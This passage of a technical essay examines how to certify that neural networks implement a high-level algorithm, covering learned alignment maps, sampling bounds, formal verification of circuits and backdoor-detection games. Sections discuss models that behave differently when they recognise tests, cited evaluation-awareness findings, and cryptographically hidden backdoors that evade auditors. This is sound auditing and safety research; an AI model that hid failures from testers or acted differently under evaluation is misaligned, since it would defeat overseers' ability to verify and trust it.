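The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but a researcher might never find it by training. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Their first task was the equality task, which takes four vectors as input. They fitted each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 more.

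With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables were no longer there, but with the most flexible maps it stayed close to 100% in all three layers. On randomly initialized networks, the best of five runs scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The high-level model's one variable records whether the giver in the second sentence is the first or the second person introduced. Changing this variable should make the network give the other name. The flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task, scored lower than their randomly initialized versions.

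These random networks fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task. They can still score high because the map can supply the answer whenever the base and source inputs differ. When the two inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the map and its inverse cancel and the network gives its own answer. Researchers should therefore always report ordinary accuracy alongside IIA. Ordinary accuracy exposes an untrained network, but it cannot show which algorithm a successful network uses.

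Another experiment tested that directly, using the task of deciding whether "(a and b) or (b and c)" is true, where a, b and c each say whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", then combines them with "or". The other computes "b" and "a or c", then combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm there, then tested both algorithms on each network. The figures are for the second layer.

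| Network trained to use | Alignment map | IIA, first algorithm | IIA, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | Rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| First algorithm | Non-linear | almost no difference from the second | almost no difference from the first |
| Second algorithm | Rotation | about 65% | about 100% |
| Second algorithm | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the algorithm that each network had learned, while the flexible maps could not tell them apart.

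In practice, even flexible maps sometimes fail to produce a good alignment. In the equality task, agreement stayed near 50% with every map for an algorithm that stores a complete copy of the first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations seemed to contain the vector. They also found no good alignment for one of five training seeds of the largest Pythia model, even though the model had learned the task. A failed search with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence against a high-level model.

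### Do the maps work on new inputs?

The first Pythia tests used new sentences but the same names as in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names that weren't used to train the map, they could no longer find an alignment for the random network. The trained network still scored 100% with a flexible map and reasonably high with a rotation.

This is good evidence that the map for the random network had learned something specific to the names. It also shows that the agreement rate can depend heavily on how a researcher splits the training and test data. Splitting by sentence gave 100% agreement for the random network, and only splitting by name revealed the problem.

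But a test on new inputs doesn't always expose an empty match. In the equality task, the inputs are random vectors of real numbers, so the test interventions almost never repeat a training input. The maps for random networks still scored over 80%. The two algorithms in the table were also tied on newly drawn vectors. A map can learn a general procedure for producing the right answers that also works on new inputs of the same type.

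### Limiting what the map can do

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while a flexible eight-layer map scored near 100% from the start. Linear maps can also fail clearly, as they did when *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched for a carry digit.

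Such a failure is hard to interpret. The network may not use a carry digit at that point, or it may store one non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent information non-linearly, and recommend linear maps only to researchers who have reason to expect linear representations. Linear maps sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, so they too may contribute part of the answer.

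*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, requiring linear maps in both directions that never lengthen a vector. This prevents a map from magnifying a tiny difference in the activations until it changes the answer.

Researchers could instead allow any map and penalize its complexity. The lookup map in the proof needs an entry for every mixed pair, which is 999,000 entries for 1,000 inputs and one variable. A rotation of the 16 activations in the equality network has only 120 free numbers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure of this type, which adds the difficulty of describing the model's structure to the difficulty of interpreting its parts. The first depends only on the model, but the second depends on what the interpreter already understands. Researchers also haven't agreed on how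 much simpler a map must be to make up for a lower IIA. Those who trained classifiers to read information from activations faced the same trade-off for years, and Sutter and colleagues write that it was never resolved.

A comparison with random networks doesn't require such a rate. The researcher fits the same type of map, with the same training budget, to a network with random weights and reports both scores. For the flexible maps on Pythia, both scores are 100%, so the trained network's score doesn't show that it learned the algorithm. A large gap would show that training made the algorithm easier to find, but a rival algorithm might produce the same gap. To test for this, the researcher can also fit the map to a deliberately wrong algorithm that solves the same task. In the networks with a known algorithm, that comparison gave gaps of about 25 and 35 points with rotations and almost none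 with flexible maps.

### Does the abstraction have to be unique?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies to Sutter and colleagues by accepting their result. It argues that a map of this kind gives a recipe for controlling the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a precise sense, but that whether the algorithm is a good explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, that several explanations may be acceptable if each supports correct predictions or successful interventions.

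This view is reasonable for someone who will use the network and the map together. It is less reassuring to an auditor who wants to know what the network does on its own, because a lookup map controls the network by computing each answer first. The auditor needs a reason independent of IIA to prefer one map over another.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers a representation divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. It proves that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it changes coordinates within blocks and then at most rearranges the blocks. Two researchers who find the same blocks can therefore describe the inside of each block differently and still agree about the effects of interventions.

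Mixing blocks can break the match. Suppose two binary coordinates, x1 and x2, stand for two separate variables, and a researcher replaces x1 with y1 = x1 XOR x2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying x2 into y1 instead of setting y1 to a fixed value. Some abstractions still hold after such mixing, but the general guarantee does not. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof mix all the activations in a layer, so this result does not guarantee that the original blocks keep their meaning.

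The result leaves open how to find the right blocks. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) addresses this for systems with a low-rank structure, in which many low-level variables play similar roles and a few hidden factors can summarize them. For these systems, it proves that a discovery algorithm identifies a causal model of those factors, and that this model is a valid abstraction of the system. The evidence for real networks is still limited. The paper tests the theory in simulations where the right abstraction is known, but it examines a network trained on arithmetic only qualitatively.

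*Position* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. For causal abstraction, it names the assumption that the correspondence between activations and high-level variables still holds under intervention. For a learned alignment, a useful statement would also include the type of map, the inputs used to fit it, and the scores that the same type of map reaches on a random network and with a wrong algorithm.

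## Networks built or trained to pass the tests

A flexible alignment map can produce a perfect score on a network that doesn't use the hypothesized algorithm. A score can also be misleading because of the network itself. A developer who has to pass an audit might train the network on the auditor's tests, and a language model might respond differently to inputs that look like tests.

The zero-failure rule still holds for networks built or trained to pass the tests, because its proof doesn't depend on how the network was made. But the certificate may not cover the behavior that matters. Failures may be too rare for random tests to find, they may depend on unaligned activations that the tests never vary, or the tests may differ noticeably from real use.

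### Failures too rare to find

Suppose a network disagrees with the high-level model on a share 2⁻⁴⁰ of interventions, or about one in a trillion. The probability that a million random tests include at least one disagreement is at most 10⁶ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a million.

| Share of interventions that fail | Chance that a million tests find a failure | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at 100 tests a second |
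|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 61% | 3.1 million | 9 hours |
| 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) | 0.09% | 3.2 billion | 1 year |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) | 0.00009% | 3.3 trillion | 1,000 years |

A million agreements rule out disagreement rates above about three in a million. That bound would hold for all three networks in the table. A failure rate of one in a trillion is usually harmless if the failures are accidental, but not if someone knows which inputs cause them and can supply those inputs.

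Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if those results give no information about where the failures are. Suppose the failures are scattered at random, so that each intervention fails with probability p. Until the first failure, the tester sees only agreements, and so could have listed in advance the tests to run in that case. Each test on that list fails with probability p, so m tests include a failure with probability at most mp. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves this limit for testers who may choose any input at any time.

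Agreements sometimes contain hints of a failure. In the first conjunction network, the raw output on (T,T) is only 0.05 above the threshold, which suggests that a small change could flip the answer. A developer who wanted to hide a failure would try to avoid such hints. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can have hidden behaviors that no efficient tester can find by querying it.

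### Activations that the tests never vary

An interchange intervention leaves the unaligned activations at their base-input values, except where the swap changes them. Tests of this kind can therefore leave some cases unchecked, however many are run.

Suppose a network for logical conjunction has two hidden activations, H1 and H2, that exactly copy the two inputs. A third activation in the same layer, U, is true only if both inputs are true. The alignment map does not assign U to any variable. Ordinary runs produce four of the eight combinations of true and false for H1, H2 and U, and swapping H1 or H2 alone adds three more.

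No single-variable swap produces the combination in which H1 and H2 are false and U is true. U is true only on the base (T,T), and a single swap there always leaves H1 or H2 true. The network can therefore output anything for this combination and still agree with the high-level model on all 32 single-variable swaps. The certificate would be free of sampling error, but it would not show that V1 and V2 alone determine the output. In Khanzadeh and colleagues' bypass networks, the output also depended on a route that the candidate models left out.

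A tester can close this gap by replacing the unaligned activations with their values from another input. The high-level model has no variable for U, so it predicts that the output won't change. Copying U from (T,T) into a run on (F,F) produces the missing combination, as does swapping H1 and H2 together, with (T,T) as the base and (F,F) as the source. So if all the high-level variables are in one layer and fully determine the output, swapping them all at once also covers the unaligned activations. If they are spread over several layers, the unaligned activations may need separate tests, and ruling out a 1% failure rate for these takes another 299.

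Changing the unaligned activations should sometimes change the output, because in some high-level models the output depends directly on part of the input, and unaligned activations may carry that part. Researchers have to declare these exceptions before testing, or they could use them to excuse any failure.

### Tests that differ from use

A measured agreement rate estimates agreement in use only if the tests resemble use. For behavioral tests of language models, this assumption is becoming doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The finding concerns behavioral tests, not interchange interventions, and it doesn't show how often the model acted differently as a result.

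A model's ability to recognize a test can bias the result in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, a model might behave well because it is being evaluated, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose a hidden behavior appears on a share p of test inputs and a share q of inputs in use. If no test triggers it, the tester has to give the same estimate for this network and for one without the behavior. The estimate is then off by at least q/2 for one of them. For m random tests, Srivastava proves that the average error across the two networks is at least

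$$\frac{q}{4}\,(1-p)^m$$

if the behavior always counts as a failure and the networks otherwise never fail. With p = 2⁻⁴⁰ and q = 10%, a million tests reduce this bound by only about a millionth of its value, from 2.5 percentage points. Srivastava also shows that randomly scattered failures are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. A large gap between p and q therefore needs another cause, such as a recognizable difference between tests and use, or someone who knows where the failures are.

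*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states a similar limit for claims about a model's alignment. Suppose a model can respond to cues that it is under evaluation, and two hypotheses about it predict the same behavior in every tested situation but different behavior elsewhere. No behavioral test limited to those situations can distinguish them. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper presents it as conditional. The paper doesn't show how often real models meet the conditions.

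Interchange interventions could differ from real use of the network in two ways. Their inputs often come from a few fixed sentences, and swaps can push activations away from their natural values. Drawing base and source inputs from records of real use removes the first difference but not the second.

Srivastava also considers a tester who reads the network's internals with a probe, a classifier that detects the hidden condition. With a perfect probe, about 990,000 samples from use are enough to estimate the risk in use to within one percentage point with 95% probability. With a probe halfway between guessing and perfect, four times as many are enough. Fewer samples may also be enough in both cases. A tester who can run the network on samples from use could also measure its failure rate directly, which takes 18,445 tests by Hoeffding's formula.

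### Training on the score

The one-step weight change that raised the first conjunction network's IIA from 81.25% to 100% is an example of interchange intervention training. This method makes the same comparisons as distributed alignment search but uses gradient descent to change the network's weights instead of the alignment map.

Geiger and colleagues developed the method to make networks more interpretable. On three tasks, including one in which a handwritten digit points to another digit, networks trained with it matched the intended high-level model better than networks trained with the other methods they tried. They proved that if the training error is zero on every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, but they checked only a sample of pairs.

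A perfect score on the training interventions is weak evidence about the rest. With 10,000 inputs there are 10⁸ ordered pairs, so a million training pairs cover at most 1% of them. A network could agree with the high-level model on every training pair and disagree on all the others. Trained networks usually generalize better than that, but measuring how well requires new interventions. The zero-failure rule applies to these new interventions even if the developer trained the network to maximize its IIA.

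New tests of the same kind as those used in training miss the same cases. Training on single-variable swaps does not directly constrain the output for the combination of H1, H2 and U that such swaps never reach. A tester should therefore include kinds of intervention that the developer didn't train on.

Developers may also retrain and try again after failing. If a developer submits 100 networks that each have a disagreement rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one passes 299 fresh tests is 99.4%. If the tester limits attempts to 100 in advance, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 757 tests per attempt. Without a limit, the tester can divide δ among the attempts as Asiaee divides it among successive looks at the data. The hundredth attempt then needs about 1,260 tests.

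### Drawing the tests after the weights are fixed

A developer who can predict which 299 interventions the tester will run can train a network to pass those and fail all others. If the tester instead draws the interventions at random after the developer has fixed the weights, a network with a disagreement rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299, however much computing power went into building it.

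The high-level model, the alignment map and the intervention distribution must also be fixed before the draw. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before the tester picks the random numbers, to prevent a later swap of the weights. If the tests come from a pool the developer knows, such as a public set of prompts, the guarantee covers only that pool, because the developer may have trained on all of it.

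Drawing the tests in secret fully restores the sampling guarantee but doesn't extend it, so failures that occur at a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ are as hard to find with secret tests as with public ones.

### Using access to the weights

Access to the weights can reveal some failures that random tests would almost never find, as Czumaj and Sohler's weight tester shows. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender with full access can detect a hidden change while the network is in use. They define detection as a game:

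1. An attacker chooses a family member, the original function, and an input distribution.
2. Chance draws one input from the distribution, called the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same family. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ on at most a share p of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

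With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if p is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the family. Rarer changes are therefore easier for the defender to detect, though random testing is more likely to miss them. The defender learns a new function from random samples of the function it received, then compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. If the change is rare, the samples almost certainly miss it, so the new function will probably give the original answer on the trigger.

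For d = 1 million and p = 2⁻⁴⁰, the proof implies that about 300 million samples per learned function keep the defender's error near 1%. Random testing would need 3.3 trillion samples to find the change. But this defender has an easier task because it already has the suspect input. The result supports monitoring a network in use but doesn't certify the network beforehand.

If a complete high-level model exists, the monitor doesn't have to learn anything. It can compare the network's output with the high-level model's on every ordinary input, though this checks only outputs.

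The learning strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of polynomial size, so efficient defenders need a family with more structure.

Decision trees are one such family. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and p is 2⁻⁴⁰:

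- An input that reaches a leaf after k checks shares that leaf with at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs.
- If the trigger's leaves in the original and altered trees have depths k and k′, the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−k−k′) of inputs. The two depths must therefore add up to at least 40.
- A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%.

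The trigger is a random input, so its leaf is almost always shallower than depth 20 in the original tree and, in those cases, deeper than 20 in the altered tree. Flagging every input that reaches depth 20 or more is therefore wrong only about 0.1% of the time and requires no extra runs.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function computes its answer. The equivalent for a neural network might look for a mechanism that is active on one input but almost never on others. A simple search for unusual activity could fail, however, and they give an example in which two logical formulas differ on a single input, yet every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs.

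The game is also an imperfect analogy for a model that learned during training to behave well only when it seems to be under test. The attacker in the game has to hide a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a trigger learned in training need not be random. But a developer's safety team can examine the training data and process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

Verifying the training process removes the need to detect a hidden change. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the developer ran an agreed training algorithm, with random numbers that the verifier supplied or checked. This guards against tampering with a standard algorithm, but it requires considerably more computing from the developer than ordinary training. It doesn't help if the agreed algorithm itself produces the unwanted behavior.

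### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for one to occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers by estimating how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per input distribution to establish the true values, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

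They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights the results to correct for the search, as in steered testing. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates how often values drawn from it would produce the token. One version splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors.

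Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches beat plain random sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which is difficult if a developer has hidden such inputs. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

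Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that input searches often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoided this but tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, for example, is the product of forty steps that each have probability 1/2. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates new ones from them. Its estimates were less biased, but some were far too low. It draws activations from a fitted distribution, which didn't always match the real one. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better.

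Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in certification, so a method that tends to overestimate is safer. But neither method provides a δ, and both rely on assumptions that a developer could try to violate. For example, the chain needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing, and the score might not rise before a well-hidden failure.

For models that behave differently when tested, Wu and Hilton propose an input distribution that gives every input that could occur in use at least a tiny probability. A tester would then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic under that distribution, with "catastrophic" defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. In principle, a tester could use the same estimators to estimate how often the network disagrees with a high-level model after a swap. So far, the two benchmark studies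 have covered only single output tokens in small models, on inputs whose tokens are drawn independently.

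## Proof over whole regions instead of sampled tests

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs with one calculation, while a researcher can test only finitely many. The first conjunction network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the base is any pair of numbers within 0.1 of (0,0), which encodes (F,F), the source is any pair within 0.1 of (1,1), which encodes (T,T), and the source's H1 value replaces the base's. H1 is then at most 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and H2, which still comes from the base, is at most 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055. The raw output is at most 0.55 + 0.055 − 1 = −0.395, so the network outputs false. The high-level model also predicts false, because V1 is true and V2 is false. This proves that the two agree on every such interchange intervention in the region, with no probability of error and without running any of them.

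### How a verifier covers a region

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries either to prove that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output or to find one that does. ReLU networks can be verified exactly because they are linear over any set of inputs that activate the same units. But 31 units have up to 2³¹ (about two billion) activity patterns, and the general problem is NP-hard, as is deciding whether a network computes the zero function.

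Practical verifiers therefore start by computing a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before it. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The CROWN family of verifiers bounds each unit by linear functions of the input, so the two terms cancel, but every non-linear step still loosens the bounds. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as "unit 5 is active" and "unit 5 is inactive", and bound each case separately.

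*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) calls bound propagation "sound but incomplete", meaning it may fail to prove a true claim but never proves a false one. To measure how much the verifier could be missing, the paper also searches for counterexamples. The largest region where the claim holds lies between the largest region where the verifier can prove it and the smallest region where the search finds a violation.

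### Circuits that hold across a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find circuits, the subsets of a network's components thought to drive a behavior. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it (patching) and checking whether the output stays close to the full network's. Finding a circuit shows which parts of the network matter, but not what algorithm they carry out.

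Their first guarantee, input robustness, holds the outside activations at fixed values, here zero. If f is the full network and f_C the circuit, it requires

$$|f_C(z) - f(z)| \le t \quad\text{for every input } z \text{ in the region}$$

where t is a tolerance. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

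The second guarantee, patching robustness, covers the activations outside the circuit. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the rest of the network takes the values it would have on another input z. For every z in the region, the output must stay within t of the full network's output on x. In the doubled network, one copy runs on z and passes its activations outside the circuit to the other copy, which runs on x. This is an interchange intervention with base x and source z, applied to the activations that supposedly don't matter. The proof therefore covers a continuous set of sources, whereas random swaps of unaligned activations test only a sample.

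Hadad and colleagues find a circuit by starting with the full network and going through its components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the circuit still passes a check without it. In the sampling version, the check compares outputs on three inputs. In the certified version, the verifier has to prove the guarantee for a region around each input.

The experiments used four small networks. Three recognize handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). Each network was tested on 100 batches of three inputs, except the GTSRB network, which was tested on 129 batches. The radius is the most that any one input value may change.

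| Network | Components | Radius | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

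The sampling version took less than a third of a second on average. The method guarantees that all the certified circuits are robust, because the verifier approved every removal. But most circuits accepted on three inputs miss the tolerance on another input very close by.

### What the failures say about sampled agreement

These figures don't show that sampled agreement rates are wrong. The sampling version tested three inputs, far fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a disagreement rate of 1%, and it tested none of the inputs around them. A circuit also counts as not robust if it fails at even one point in the region, however rare failures are.

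The gap between the worst case and a typical case can be very large. On MNIST, each of 784 pixels may change by up to 0.01. A linear function that weights all the pixels equally changes most when every pixel changes by the full 0.01 in the same direction. If the pixel changes are random and independent, with an average of zero, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of reaching even a fifth of that maximum below one in six million. Random sampling inside the region would almost never find a failure that requires such a large change, and someone interested only in the disagreement rate would have little reason to worry about it.

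How many circuits count as robust also depends on the tolerance. On MNIST, a circuit fails if its raw score for the correct digit differs from the full network's by more than 2, even if both choose the same digit. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, the share of sampled circuits that were robust rose from 19.2% to 73%.

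Certifying larger regions makes the circuits less useful as explanations. At a radius of 0.05 on MNIST, no sampled circuit was robust, and the certified ones kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

### Patching with every reachable activation

For the second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting the outside activations to zero or to their average over 100 training inputs. They then checked all the circuits against every activation that inputs in the region can produce.

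| Network | Robust, zero patching | Robust, mean patching | Average size: zero, mean, certified | Average time, certified | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 s | 31% |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 s | 12% |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 s | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 s | 2% |

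The robustness figures exclude checks that timed out, so for zero patching on CIFAR-10, the robust share of all batches could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

On MNIST the certified circuits are smaller than the others, but the size of a patching-robust circuit can only be interpreted together with the size of its region. The region surrounds x, so the outside activations can only move a little from their normal values. If the region shrank to the single point x, they wouldn't move at all, and every circuit would pass, including an empty one. Halving the radius on MNIST reduced the average certified circuit from 17.0 neurons to 11.3. In a related experiment, one run returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues left out of their results.

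### Minimal circuits and the cost of finding them

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but removing components one at a time may not find it. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes x2 by combining six parts with XOR. One part is x2, two are x1, two are x1 XOR x2, and the last is always 0.

- The circuit {x2, x1, x1} works, and removing any single part breaks it, but removing both copies of x1 together does not.
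- The circuit {x1, x1 XOR x2} works, and no part or group of parts can go, yet the single part x2 would have been enough.

So even a perfectly faithful circuit with nothing to spare may be one of several, and they can suggest different mechanisms.

Removing components one at a time leads to a circuit with no removable group if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the verifier checks both guarantees together, the patching region contains the input region, and activations from different inputs in the patching region can be combined freely. They also give a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If removing some small group of components always breaks the behavior, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest circuit is therefore at least as large as the smallest set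 with a member from every such group. On MNIST, some circuits found by the simple search matched this bound, which proves that they were as small as possible.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard such questions are for multilayer perceptrons, the basic type of fully connected network.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
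|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons whose patching produces a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it can't lose | polynomial time | open |

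The first row distinguishes a circuit that works on a few known inputs from one that works on every input. Existing satisfiability solvers can search for the first kind. Finding the second kind means deciding whether some circuit matches the network on every input, and combining "some" with "every" puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it. The problem remains hard even if we limit the network's depth or accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest.

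The last row is easy because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, so a binary search can find a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. With 72 components, that takes seven checks. One pass through all the components takes 72 checks, and repeating the pass until no more components can be removed takes up to 2,628. In the certified version, every check is a call to the verifier.

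These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues write that the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Shorter proofs from a better description

Earlier work tried to prove facts about a network's entire input space. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

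The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number five below the maximum gets about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum. Gross and colleagues used this description to shorten the proof.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
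| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on the simplified inputs, which contain only the maximum, the last number and at most one other value, it is also right on inputs that mix those values. The third proof treats all numbers well below the maximum as equally bad, since they receive little attention. Together these steps cut the work by a factor of about 67 million, but they also lower the guarantee by almost 30 percentage points.

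The loss comes from the parts the description leaves out, because a proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these worst cases may be incompatible. For example, the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) is at least the minimum of f plus the minimum of g, but the two minima may need different values of y. In the third proof, Gross and colleagues average g over z and add the result to f before minimizing, so one minimization handles most of the dependence on y. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

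Error bounds become looser when a proof combines several approximations. The table of attention scores between numbers is almost entirely a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, but the table is a product of several weight matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, the bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error and proves nothing useful about accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

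Sampling is much simpler for a claim about average accuracy. Fifty-nine correct answers on random inputs rule out an error rate of 5% at δ = 0.05. The proof removes δ and also helps show how well the description fits the network, because a better fit tends to give a tighter guarantee at a given proof length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy.

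Testing examples alone becomes impractical when a claim must hold for every input. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) divides the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks according to the values of t input positions. A transformer with one spare attention head can recognize a single block and answer differently on it. A tester who doesn't look at the weights needs at least one example from each block to rule out every such transformer, so the number of examples can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

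Proofs from the weights have not scaled far either. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have written these proofs by hand. The paper starts to apply the approach to crosscoders, which describe several layers with one shared set of features, but leaves a formal proof to future work.

Another response is to give up worst-case bounds. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how the weights transform the distribution of inputs and uses that to estimate the average output. For wide networks with random weights, this was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, but the estimate doesn't certify anything.

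### The largest networks with a guarantee

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published proof that a high-level model matches an unmodified language model from input to output, even over a small region. The largest network in Hadad and colleagues' experiments has about 270,000 parameters. Guarantees exist for larger networks, but they cover less.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify single layers of GPT-2. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real activations when words in a sentence change to synonyms, and do the same for transcoders, which imitate one part of a layer. Each bound covers a region that contains mixtures of synonyms as well as the synonyms themselves. An appendix gives results for other language models. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters in its smallest version, and the largest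 model in the study has about two billion.

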